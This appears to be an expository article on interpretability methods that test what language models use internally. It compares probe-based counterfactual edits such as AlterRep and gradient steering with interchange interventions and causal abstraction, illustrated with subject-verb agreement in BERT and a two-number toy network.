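# Probe counterfactuals and interchange interventions: two ways to test what a neural network uses

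## Hidden states, probes and interventions

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns properties of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, often contain information about such a property, but the network may not use that information to produce its output. Inspecting the activations can't show whether it does, so researchers change them and observe the output. They mainly do this either by using a trained classifier to set the property to a chosen value or by copying in activations that the network computed on a different input. The two methods rest on different assumptions and sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same network.

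### Layers and hidden states

Most of this work is on language models. A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Some older models, such as BERT, fill in a blank instead. The network processes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of activations for each position in the text. This vector is the *hidden state* at that layer and position for that input. The standard small version of BERT has twelve layers, and each hidden state has 768 entries. A *forward pass* is one run from the text through all the layers to the output.

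Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the hidden state where it might have overwritten it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step out. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer takes the hidden states h and computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms the information already there. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, whatever an early layer contributes tends to remain, even if no later layer uses it. Later layers receive information about the text only through the hidden states of the layer before.

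### Subject-verb agreement

A standard test case is subject-verb agreement. In English a present-tense verb takes its number from the head noun of its subject, however many words stand between them. Giulianelli and colleagues, in *Under the Hood* (2018), call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor, since it might pull the verb the wrong way. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a collection of 29 linguistic tests for interpretability methods, use pairs like this one:

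- The author near the senators **is**
- The authors near the senators **are**

The model receives the text up to "senators", and the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". "Senators" is plural in both inputs, so a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "are" each time. Two inputs that, like these, differ only in the property under study are called a *minimal pair*.

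Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because the correct verb form depends on the subject's grammatical number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that a model cannot solve without number, so success shows that the model uses number somehow. The layer, position and part of the hidden state that hold this information still have to be found. In natural text, even the inference that the model uses number is a little less certain, because a sentence can contain other cues. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) mentions one such cue, an embedded verb that agrees with the same subject.

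### Probes

To find out whether a hidden state encodes number, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a labelled property from hidden states while the network itself stays frozen. They run the network on many sentences whose subject number they know and store the hidden state at one layer and position each time. They then fit the classifier to these pairs of state and label, and score it on sentences that were not in the training set. The usual choice is a linear probe, which for number has the form

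P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + c)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h; w · h is the weighted sum; c is a constant; and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and c. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, with plural at one end and singular at the other. Lasri and colleagues used linear probes of this kind at every layer of BERT and removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural.

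A probe's high score can come partly from the probe itself rather than the hidden state. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word type a random label and trained probes to predict it. The hidden states should not encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real property and accuracy on the random labels, shows how much of the score the hidden states account for. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer them. However, Davies and Khakzar point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that neural networks are highly nonlinear and may well encode some properties nonlinearly, especially in the early and middle layers. A linear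 probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Why decoding does not show use

Even if a probe is simple, has high selectivity and reads number almost perfectly, the network may not use what the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, attributes this problem to the set-up. Researchers train the network once, record its hidden states, and then fit the probe to those records alone, without involving the network's task or its answers. A good probe shows that the hidden states correlate with the property, which can be true whatever the later layers do.

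In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can read a property that a network has no use for. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of networks saw only examples in which both sentences had a singular subject, so subject number could not help with the task. A comparison set was trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both sets for subject number, with chance accuracy at 50%. For two of the architectures, probes were nearly as accurate after singular-only training as after ordinary training, with 78.9% versus 81.5% for one and 78.8% versus 79.5% for the other.

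Part of the explanation is that the networks began with word vectors that already carried grammatical information from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, accuracy fell to between 67% and 71%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. An automatic parser had sorted the sentences, and its labels matched the reference labels only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably slipped into the "singular" set. A further experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The task depended on the first letter of each string, and the experimenters inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings as noise. Probes still detected the c well above chance.

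### Intervening on a hidden state

If records of hidden states cannot show what a network uses, researchers can change a hidden state and observe the effect. In an *intervention*, the researcher pauses the forward pass at a chosen layer, replaces the hidden state h with another vector h̃, and lets the run continue. The weights and the operations of the later layers stay the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as do(h := h̃), a notation from causal inference that distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value.

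*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) describes the procedure for subject-verb agreement. An experimenter runs a sentence with a singular subject through the network up to some layer, edits the hidden state so that it encodes a plural subject, and runs the remaining layers on the edited state. The experimenter then compares the new prediction with the original. If the prediction after "The author near the senators" changes from "is" to "are", the later layers responded to the edit.

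The crudest intervention deletes a property without replacing it with another value. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to the final hidden states of BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to a hidden state may hurt performance. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. But deleting this property didn't hurt BERT's word prediction, which was 94.0% accurate before and 94.2% after. Deleting part of speech reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random control left it near 90%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had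 no clear relation to how much the deletion hurt word prediction. The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

BERT appears to use its encoding of subject number. Lasri and colleagues distinguish a *functional* encoding, which the network relies on, from a *spurious* one, which a probe can read but the network ignores. When they deleted the linear encoding of number, BERT got worse at subject-verb agreement, so they judged the encoding functional. Hao instead flipped the encoding to its opposite value. BERT chose the correct verb form 91% of the time before the flip and the wrong one up to 85% of the time after it. A property that a probe decodes well can therefore matter a great deal to the network, but whether it does has to be checked case by case.

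An attribute that a probe can read may also affect the output in one place and not in another. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a language model infers the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes read this attribute best at layer 8, where changing it did nothing, and changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference within a single probe. The probe predicted whether Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, would answer "true" or "false", and they broke its direction into many smaller features. Only 12 of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high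 only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. On held-out data the difference shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the evidence that there is a difference is stronger than the evidence for its size.

A network can also use hidden states from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer hidden states changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. This may still be consistent with the principle, stated by Lasri and colleagues, that a network can use only what could in principle be extracted from its hidden states. The probes may have missed information that was present, or the hidden states may carry an intermediate result that the network needs for counting but that is not itself a count.

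Deletion experiments that show no effect also need careful interpretation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions the probes used barely changed accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, destroyed accuracy. However, a further test indicated that the same directions help determine where that attention goes. An edit can therefore have no visible effect at one point even though the network uses the information elsewhere or has a second copy that takes over.

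### A network with two numbers

In a real network nobody knows beforehand which encodings are functional, and so there is no answer key against which to check a method. A toy network supplies one. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b). The network answers "plural" when a is positive and "singular" otherwise. It never reads b. Two versions of it differ only in the hidden states that their inputs produce:

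| | Plural inputs give | Singular inputs give | The network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | "plural" to plural inputs, "singular" to singular ones |
| Case B | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) | "singular" to every input |

In Case A, the network uses number through a, while b holds a second copy that has no effect. In Case B, only b varies with number, so the network encodes number without using it. A probe that predicts "plural" whenever b is positive is always right in both cases. In Case A, a probe based only on a would be equally accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish the two probes.

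Researchers can tell what the toy network uses by reading its rule, but with a language model they have only the edit and its effect. If the edit changes the answer, it shows that the later layers respond to the edited state. That state may not resemble any the network reaches by itself, so it is unclear what the change shows about the unedited network.

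## Setting a property to a chosen value with a probe

A *probe counterfactual* is a hidden state that a researcher has edited, using a probe, to encode a chosen value of a property. To set subject number to plural, for example, the researcher needs a probe trained on hidden states labelled with subject number. Given a new hidden state h, the researcher uses the probe to compute an edited state h̃ that stays close to h but that the probe classifies as plural.

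This procedure needs no second input, which helps when a property has no obvious minimal pair. Researchers can set the subject of "The author near the senators" to plural inside the network without running "The authors near the senators". The probe is also fitted without the network's outputs, so if the edit changes "is" to "are", the probe wasn't fitted to produce that change. A drawback is that the fitting doesn't direct the probe towards the parts of the hidden state that later layers use. Researchers also sometimes use the outputs to choose the edit's settings. Hao, for instance, tried nine combinations of edit strength and number of directions, and concentrated on the one that changed BERT's verbs most.

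### Finding the directions

AlterRep is a method for making such edits with linear classifiers. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced it to study how BERT handles grammar. It gets its directions from iterative nullspace projection, the technique that amnesic probing also uses and that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed for removing information such as gender from word vectors. The technique works as follows:

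1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the first direction, w₁.
2. Delete the component along w₁ from every hidden state, so that h becomes h − (w₁ · h)w₁. The first classifier now gets zero from every state.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains to get w₂, delete that component too, and repeat.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which it gives zero, and step 2 moves each state to the nearest point in that set. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry partial information about the same property, and a new classifier can use what remains after the first round. In the gender experiment, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender from the cleaned vectors 85% of the time, because the technique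 removes only the information that linear classifiers can read.

AlterRep relies on the fact that each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When a linear classifier starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent on a standard (convex) loss, its weight vector is a sum of multiples of the training vectors. After the first deletion, no training vector has a component along w₁, so w₂, which is a sum of their multiples, has none either.

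AlterRep runs for a fixed number of rounds, m. More rounds capture more of the encoding, but the later directions are less connected to the property, and after 768 rounds on BERT the directions would span the whole hidden state. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran into this problem when they repeated part of the amnesic probing study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of three grammatical properties, iterative nullspace projection deleted more than 700 directions, and deleting as many random directions hurt BERT's word prediction even more. They also tried mean projection, which takes one direction per label from the difference between average hidden states. It needed at most 45 directions, and deleting those hurt prediction more than deleting random ones for all three properties. The AlterRep experiments used only eight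 directions, so the problem is less severe there, but they may have left some of the encoding untouched.

### Flipping the signs

Once the m directions are fixed, any hidden state splits into its components along them and a remainder:

h = h_N + Σ h_w

Here h_w = (w · h)w is the component along direction w, the sum runs over all m directions, and h_N is whatever is left. The classifiers get zero from h_N, so AlterRep leaves it alone and changes only the components. For a property with a positive and a negative value, Ravfogel and colleagues define the two edited states as

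h⁺ = h_N + α Σ (−1)^(1 − SIGN(w · h)) h_w

h⁻ = h_N + α Σ (−1)^(SIGN(w · h)) h_w

where SIGN(x) is 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the edit. The power of −1 acts as a switch. In h⁺ it reverses every component that lies on the negative side of its classifier's boundary and keeps the sign of the others. The result is the same as replacing each score w · h with α|w · h|, so every classifier now predicts the positive value. Because the directions are perpendicular, reversing one component doesn't alter what the other classifiers read.

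With α = 1, each reversed component moves to its mirror image across the boundary. A larger α pushes all the components further from the boundary, including those that already had the right sign. The edit scales a state's existing distance from the boundary rather than moving the state to a typical value for the target class, so a state that started near the boundary hardly moves. Canby and colleagues measured how reliably such edits install the target value and how much else they disturb, and found that both vary between methods.

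Hao's edit of subject number in BERT uses directions from the same technique but reverses every component, whichever side it was on. The strength parameter is also scaled differently. A value of 1 deletes the components, 2 reverses them without changing their size, and 5, the setting that produced the 85% error rate, reverses them and makes them four times as large. To check for side effects, Hao applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same operation along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 53. The number directions therefore seem to encode little besides number.

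### Relative clauses in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues tested a property that affects agreement indirectly, namely whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb comes after the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A network that treats the blank as inside the clause would instead make the verb agree with "officers" and predict "are". If BERT uses its encoding of the clause boundary, editing the hidden state at the blank to encode "inside the clause" should raise the probability of the wrong verb, and editing it to encode "outside" should lower it. Neither edit should matter when both nouns have the same number or the sentence has no relative clause.

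The classifiers learned to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences came from templates that put the same word in both positions. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, which rarely marks number in English, so the directions were unlikely to encode verb number by accident.

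Ravfogel and colleagues edited one layer at a time, using eight directions and α = 4. They measured the probability of error, P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)), with "is" and "are" as the two verbs. It averaged 8% before any edit. In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, the "inside" edit raised the error probability most at layer 7 of 12, by 14 percentage points. The "outside" edit lowered it most at layer 6, by 2 points, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped.

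This second effect is understandably small, since BERT usually encoded the blank as outside the clause already and had few errors left to correct. In sentences where BERT had first preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 percentage points and led BERT to prefer the right verb in up to 30% of cases. Even the larger effects are partial. After the "inside" edit, the average error was about 22%, so BERT still mostly favoured the correct verb. Either the boundary is only one of the things that determine its choice, or the eight directions captured only part of how BERT encodes the boundary.

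The control results fit the hypothesis. Neither edit changed the error probability significantly in sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. Edits along ten random eight-dimensional subspaces produced very small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, although less strongly, so BERT's encoding of clause boundaries seems partly general. The size of α mattered little at lower values, but at 6, and more so at 8, the edit began to raise errors in the control sentences as well, perhaps because the edited states had moved too far from those BERT produces itself.

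Results were less consistent in larger and smaller versions of BERT. The 24-layer version showed the predicted changes in its middle layers. In the smaller versions, random edits had larger effects, and the relative-clause edit had a greater effect than they did only at particular layers and only in the "inside" direction. No layer of the two-layer version showed the pattern.

Probes identified words inside relative clauses with over 90% accuracy at every layer of the 12-layer BERT above the initial word vectors, but the edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. Those effects show that the property influences the output. The other layers may carry the information without BERT using it there, or the edits may have failed to change what BERT uses. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against reading too much into such negative results. Linear classifiers supplied the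 directions, while BERT's layers are nonlinear and may process an edited state in ways that a linear analysis doesn't capture.

In Hao's study, for example, edits to subject number had no effect in layers 10 to 12 when the probes were trained on hidden states at the subject's position. When Hao trained new probes on states at the verb's position and edited there, BERT's accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. The top layers did use a linear encoding of number, but it had moved to the verb's position.

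### Following the probe's gradient

AlterRep computes the edited state in a single step from linear classifiers. The main alternative moves the hidden state gradually until the probe predicts the target. Starting from h̃ = h, each step applies

h̃ ← h̃ − δ ∇L(p(h̃), target)

where p is the probe, L measures how far its prediction is from the target, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the hidden state, and δ is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed. It can be any differentiable network, linear or not.

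Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues' *Under the Hood* with the first demonstration that a trained probe can steer a model. The paper describes a single step, just after the subject of a sentence, that moves the state of an LSTM towards the subject's correct grammatical number. An LSTM is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries its state forward. The share of sentences in which the network ranked the right verb above the wrong one rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless sentences. General damage to the state can't explain this result, because the edit corrected errors, whereas most edits in this literature try to induce them.

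Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited the representation in many small steps, stopping only when 5,000 in a row had brought no improvement. Their target could be a complete grammatical analysis of the sentence, rather than just a two-valued label. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb should be plural if both the boy and the dog are falling and singular if only the dog is. One probe predicted how far apart each pair of words lies in the sentence's grammatical tree. Edits towards the plural analysis with this probe made plural verbs more likely in a BERT model trained to fill in blanks. Edits with a second probe, which predicted each word's depth in the tree, had no consistent effect, although that probe also performed well.

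Ravfogel and colleagues regard gradient edits as more expressive than AlterRep but harder to control. With AlterRep, α has a simple geometric meaning, and every classifier will provably predict the target. A gradient edit is only meant to lower the loss, and its path through the space of hidden states depends on the probe's shape.

A simpler edit adds the probe's weight vector for the target value to the hidden state. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies this edit to transformers trained on several variants of the board game Othello, changing the state of one square at every layer. A probe from one variant steered the network's play in another nearly as well as that variant's own probe, even where the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. Board games suit such experiments because the rules determine exactly what a successful edit should do. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal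 Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the edit empties an occupied square or changes its owner. The test uses only edited boards that are still legal and allow different moves from before, and compares the network's predicted moves with the newly legal ones.

### Probe edits on the toy network

The two-number network shows how an edit can fail. Suppose the starting state is the singular state (−1, −3), the target is plural, and α = 1. In Case A, the network reads a and ignores the copy in b. If the probe's direction is (1, 3), the whole state lies along it, so the remainder is (0, 0) and reversing the component gives (1, 3). Plural inputs produce this same state, so the network answers "plural".

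Now suppose the probe relies on b alone. Its direction is (0, 1), the component along it is (0, −3), and the remainder is (−1, 0). Reversing the component gives (−1, 3), which matches no input in Case A. Since a is still negative, the network answers "singular". A researcher would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number. The same probe and edit also give (−1, 3) and "singular" in Case B, where the network in fact doesn't use number.

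| | Probe's direction | Edited state | Answer after the edit | Does the network use number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | "plural" | Yes |
| Case A | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | "singular" | Yes |
| Case B | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | "singular" | No |

The last two rows differ only in the fact the researcher wants to know. A larger α would not help, since it would only increase b.

A second round of nullspace projection would distinguish the two cases. Deleting b in Case A leaves plural inputs at (1, 0) and singular inputs at (−1, 0), so a new classifier can still read number from a. Reversing both components then yields (1, 3), and the answer changes. In Case B, every input gives (−1, 0) after the first deletion, so no information about number remains. With real hidden states, however, a few rounds may not find the copy of the number information that the network uses.

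### Encodings that a probe misses

Redundant copies like the one in Case A occur in language models. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split the 768 entries of BERT's hidden states into two halves and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. In a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, the estimates were 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) for the two halves and 2.8 for the full state. A probe could therefore ignore either half and lose little information about depth.

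Tucker and colleagues added dropout to stop probes from doing this. Dropout hides a random subset of the hidden state's entries at each training step, so the probe has to use every copy of the information, and an edit through it changes them all. The 2021 study found that grammatical edits had little effect on a question-answering model and suggested that the model might not use syntax. In the 2022 experiments, on a different question-answering BERT, edits through ordinary probes again had small or noisy effects. Edits through dropout probes shifted the answers much more, and in the predicted direction. The dropout probes were slightly worse at predicting grammatical structure, so better decoding can't explain the difference.

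Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still never shifted by more than 1%, whichever probe the researchers used. This is better evidence than the 2021 result that a model does not use the probed property, because dropout probes guard against one known way of missing an encoding. Dropout also does not always make much difference. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) used probe edits to give an image classifier information about whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The classifier's accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and to 54% with dropout. In a driving simulation where edits gave one car information about another that it had failed to detect, dropout made no significant difference.

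A probe can also miss the network's encoding because of how the researcher fits it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed linear probes that predict a continuous quantity. They described the hidden states by perpendicular directions along which the states vary independently (their principal components) and showed that the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

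where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularisation. Without the penalty, λ is 0. A direction along which the states hardly vary can then receive an enormous weight, even if it has only a slight and accidental relation to the target.

One test of this used a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. Each probe read the network's running estimate of which state the process was in. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, but edits through it barely changed the output. 91.5% of its squared weight was on one direction with practically no variance. A penalised probe had about forty times the prediction error, yet edits through it brought the output close to the correct one, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the unpenalised probe. The usual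 check for overfitting would not have exposed the problem, because the unpenalised probe also predicted well on held-out sequences.

The pattern was the same for people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Changing its hidden states along the unpenalised probe's direction did not reduce the error, while using the penalised probe's direction roughly halved it. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the outputs, so their better probes lack some of the independence from outputs that probe counterfactuals normally have. Their formula also applies only to probes that predict a quantity, whereas most probes, including those in AlterRep, choose between categories.

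## Swapping in activations from another input

An *interchange intervention* edits a hidden state without a probe. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and copies some of its activations into the network's run on another input, the *base*. The researcher chooses the *site* to copy, which is usually the hidden state at one layer and position but can also be a single neuron or several positions at once.

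If h_S(x) stands for the activations at site S on input x, the intervention runs the network N on the base b while holding the site at its value on the source s:

N(b; S ← s) = the output on b under do(h_S := h_S(s))

The method needs no labels or training, and the network computes the inserted activations on a real input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites the use of real activations as a common argument for such swaps over edits that add noise or insert constants. Many researchers call the method activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) recommends using that name for edits to hidden states in general, because some papers also use it for deletions and other changes that involve no source input.

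### One swap on a minimal pair

In this example, the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators". The site is the layer 6 hidden state at the position of the subject noun.

1. Run the network on the source and store the hidden state at layer 6 for "authors".
2. Run it on the base up to layer 6 and replace the hidden state for "author" with the stored one.
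3. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those the base gives by itself.

If the swap makes "are" the more likely verb, the hidden state at that site contains information that differs between the two inputs and that later layers use to predict the verb. If nothing changes, the network may already have moved the information elsewhere, as Hao found in the top layers of BERT.

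The result is certain in advance at the two ends of the network. The inputs differ only in the subject noun, so swapping its initial word vector turns the base into the source. Swapping after the last layer, at the position where the network predicts the verb, produces the source's prediction. Only the sites in between are informative, and researchers typically repeat the swap at many of them to trace the information's path.

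The two-number network has a single hidden state, so a whole-vector swap replaces everything the network goes on to read:

| | Base state (singular) | Source state (plural) | State after the swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | "singular" | "plural" |
| Case B | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | "singular" | "singular" |

The swap leads to the right conclusion in both cases. It succeeds in Case A, where the edit with a probe on b alone failed, because it copies a along with b. But the swap puts the network in exactly the state the source produces, so the researcher could have learned as much by running the network on the source. The swap also doesn't show which of the two numbers mattered. In a transformer, a swap at one position leaves the other positions with their base values, so the output may match the base's, the source's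 or neither.

### Origins in mediation analysis

The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. A drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may then affect the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as intermediate steps. Researchers can run a network on the same text with and without a change, whereas in a drug trial they cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

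Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a given neuron, called the neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to its value on "man". To measure the direct effect, they gave the model "man" and held the neuron at its value on "nurse". Both are interchange interventions, with base and source swapped.

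The effects were concentrated in a few components. One experiment swapped the attention weights of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. It used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "he" in place of "she" in the source. In the smallest standard GPT-2, swapping the weights of 10 heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144.

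### Predicting the output with a high-level model

Vig and colleagues measured how far a swap moved the output. In a stronger test, the researcher also predicts what the output should be, using a *high-level model*, a small explicit algorithm that the network might implement. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that it first computes P = X + Y and then P + Z. On the base (4, 2, 8), this algorithm computes P = 6 and answers 14. On the source (2, 9, 7), it computes P = 11 and answers 18. If we take P from the source and keep Z from the base, the answer is 11 + 8 = 19.

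The researcher then picks a site in the network that might hold P and makes the same swap there. If the network answers 19, the result supports the hypothesis. A general disturbance is unlikely to produce that number, since it is not the correct answer to either input.

Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts gave this comparison a formal basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with an equation for each. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, so it means the same thing at both levels. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition for a match in terms of swaps. Writing A for the algorithm and V for the variable paired with site S, it is

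N(b; S ← s) = A(b; V ← s) for every base b and source s

When this holds, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. If the task is small, researchers can check every case. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. The network has only 81 possible inputs, and they confirmed that it matches its algorithm on all swaps, including more than half a million that use two sources at once.

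Trained networks rarely match on every pair, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (all swaps tested)

If every input is paired only with itself, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary task accuracy. Some evaluations filter the inputs first, as Mueller and colleagues do by dropping every pair in which the network gets the base or the source wrong. Their scores therefore cover only cases the network can solve.

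A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fail on swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons. The network reports whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1) or not (0):

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ holds the first input. Then replacing h₁ on the base (0, 1) with its value on the source (1, 1) should produce "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false". This failure counts against the claim that h₁ holds the first input, and it happens because each neuron mixes both inputs. It doesn't rule out the algorithm, because swapping along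 a direction that undoes the mixing gives the predicted answer every time.

### Seven million swaps in BERT

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reported the first test of this kind on a language model and defined the interchange intervention under that name. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The high-level model first determines how the two words are related and then reverses the result if the sentences contain "not".

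The network was a BERT model that performed the task well. Linear probes could decode the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 candidate sites, so they did little to narrow down where BERT might use it. The researchers tried swaps at all 36 sites and chose the most promising one, the hidden state at layer 3 for the changed word in the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps at that site, one for every pairing of their 2,678 examples. If BERT follows the algorithm, a source with the same word relation should leave the answer unchanged, and a source with the opposite relation should reverse it.

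BERT's answers followed this prediction perfectly only within certain groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth, so chance doesn't explain the match. Still, 98 examples are less than 4% of the data, and they involve only 13 of its 69 more specific words. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT implements the algorithm at least in part. They note that BERT might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, or that whole hidden states might be too coarse a unit to swap.

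Their criterion was also strict, because a single failed swap between two examples kept them out of the same group. IIA avoids this by averaging, but an average can be hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or a misleading account of the network. They suggest assigning different algorithms to different inputs. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single algorithms matched a version of GPT-2 perfectly on at most half of the inputs, while one combination matched it perfectly on 75%.

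### The source determines what a swap tests

Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to add three numbers and compared several hypotheses about what it holds at each layer. With the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (2, 9, 7), each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

| What the swap carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 14 |
| X | 12 |
| Y | 21 |
| Z | 13 |
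| X + Y | 19 |
| Y + Z | 20 |
| X + Z | 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 |

Another source may not separate the hypotheses. The paper illustrates the procedure with the source (3, 9, 7), whose first two numbers add up to 12 (the paper mistakenly gives 11). X + Y and Y + Z then both predict 20, while X and Z both predict 13, so an answer of 20 would support X + Y and Y + Z equally.

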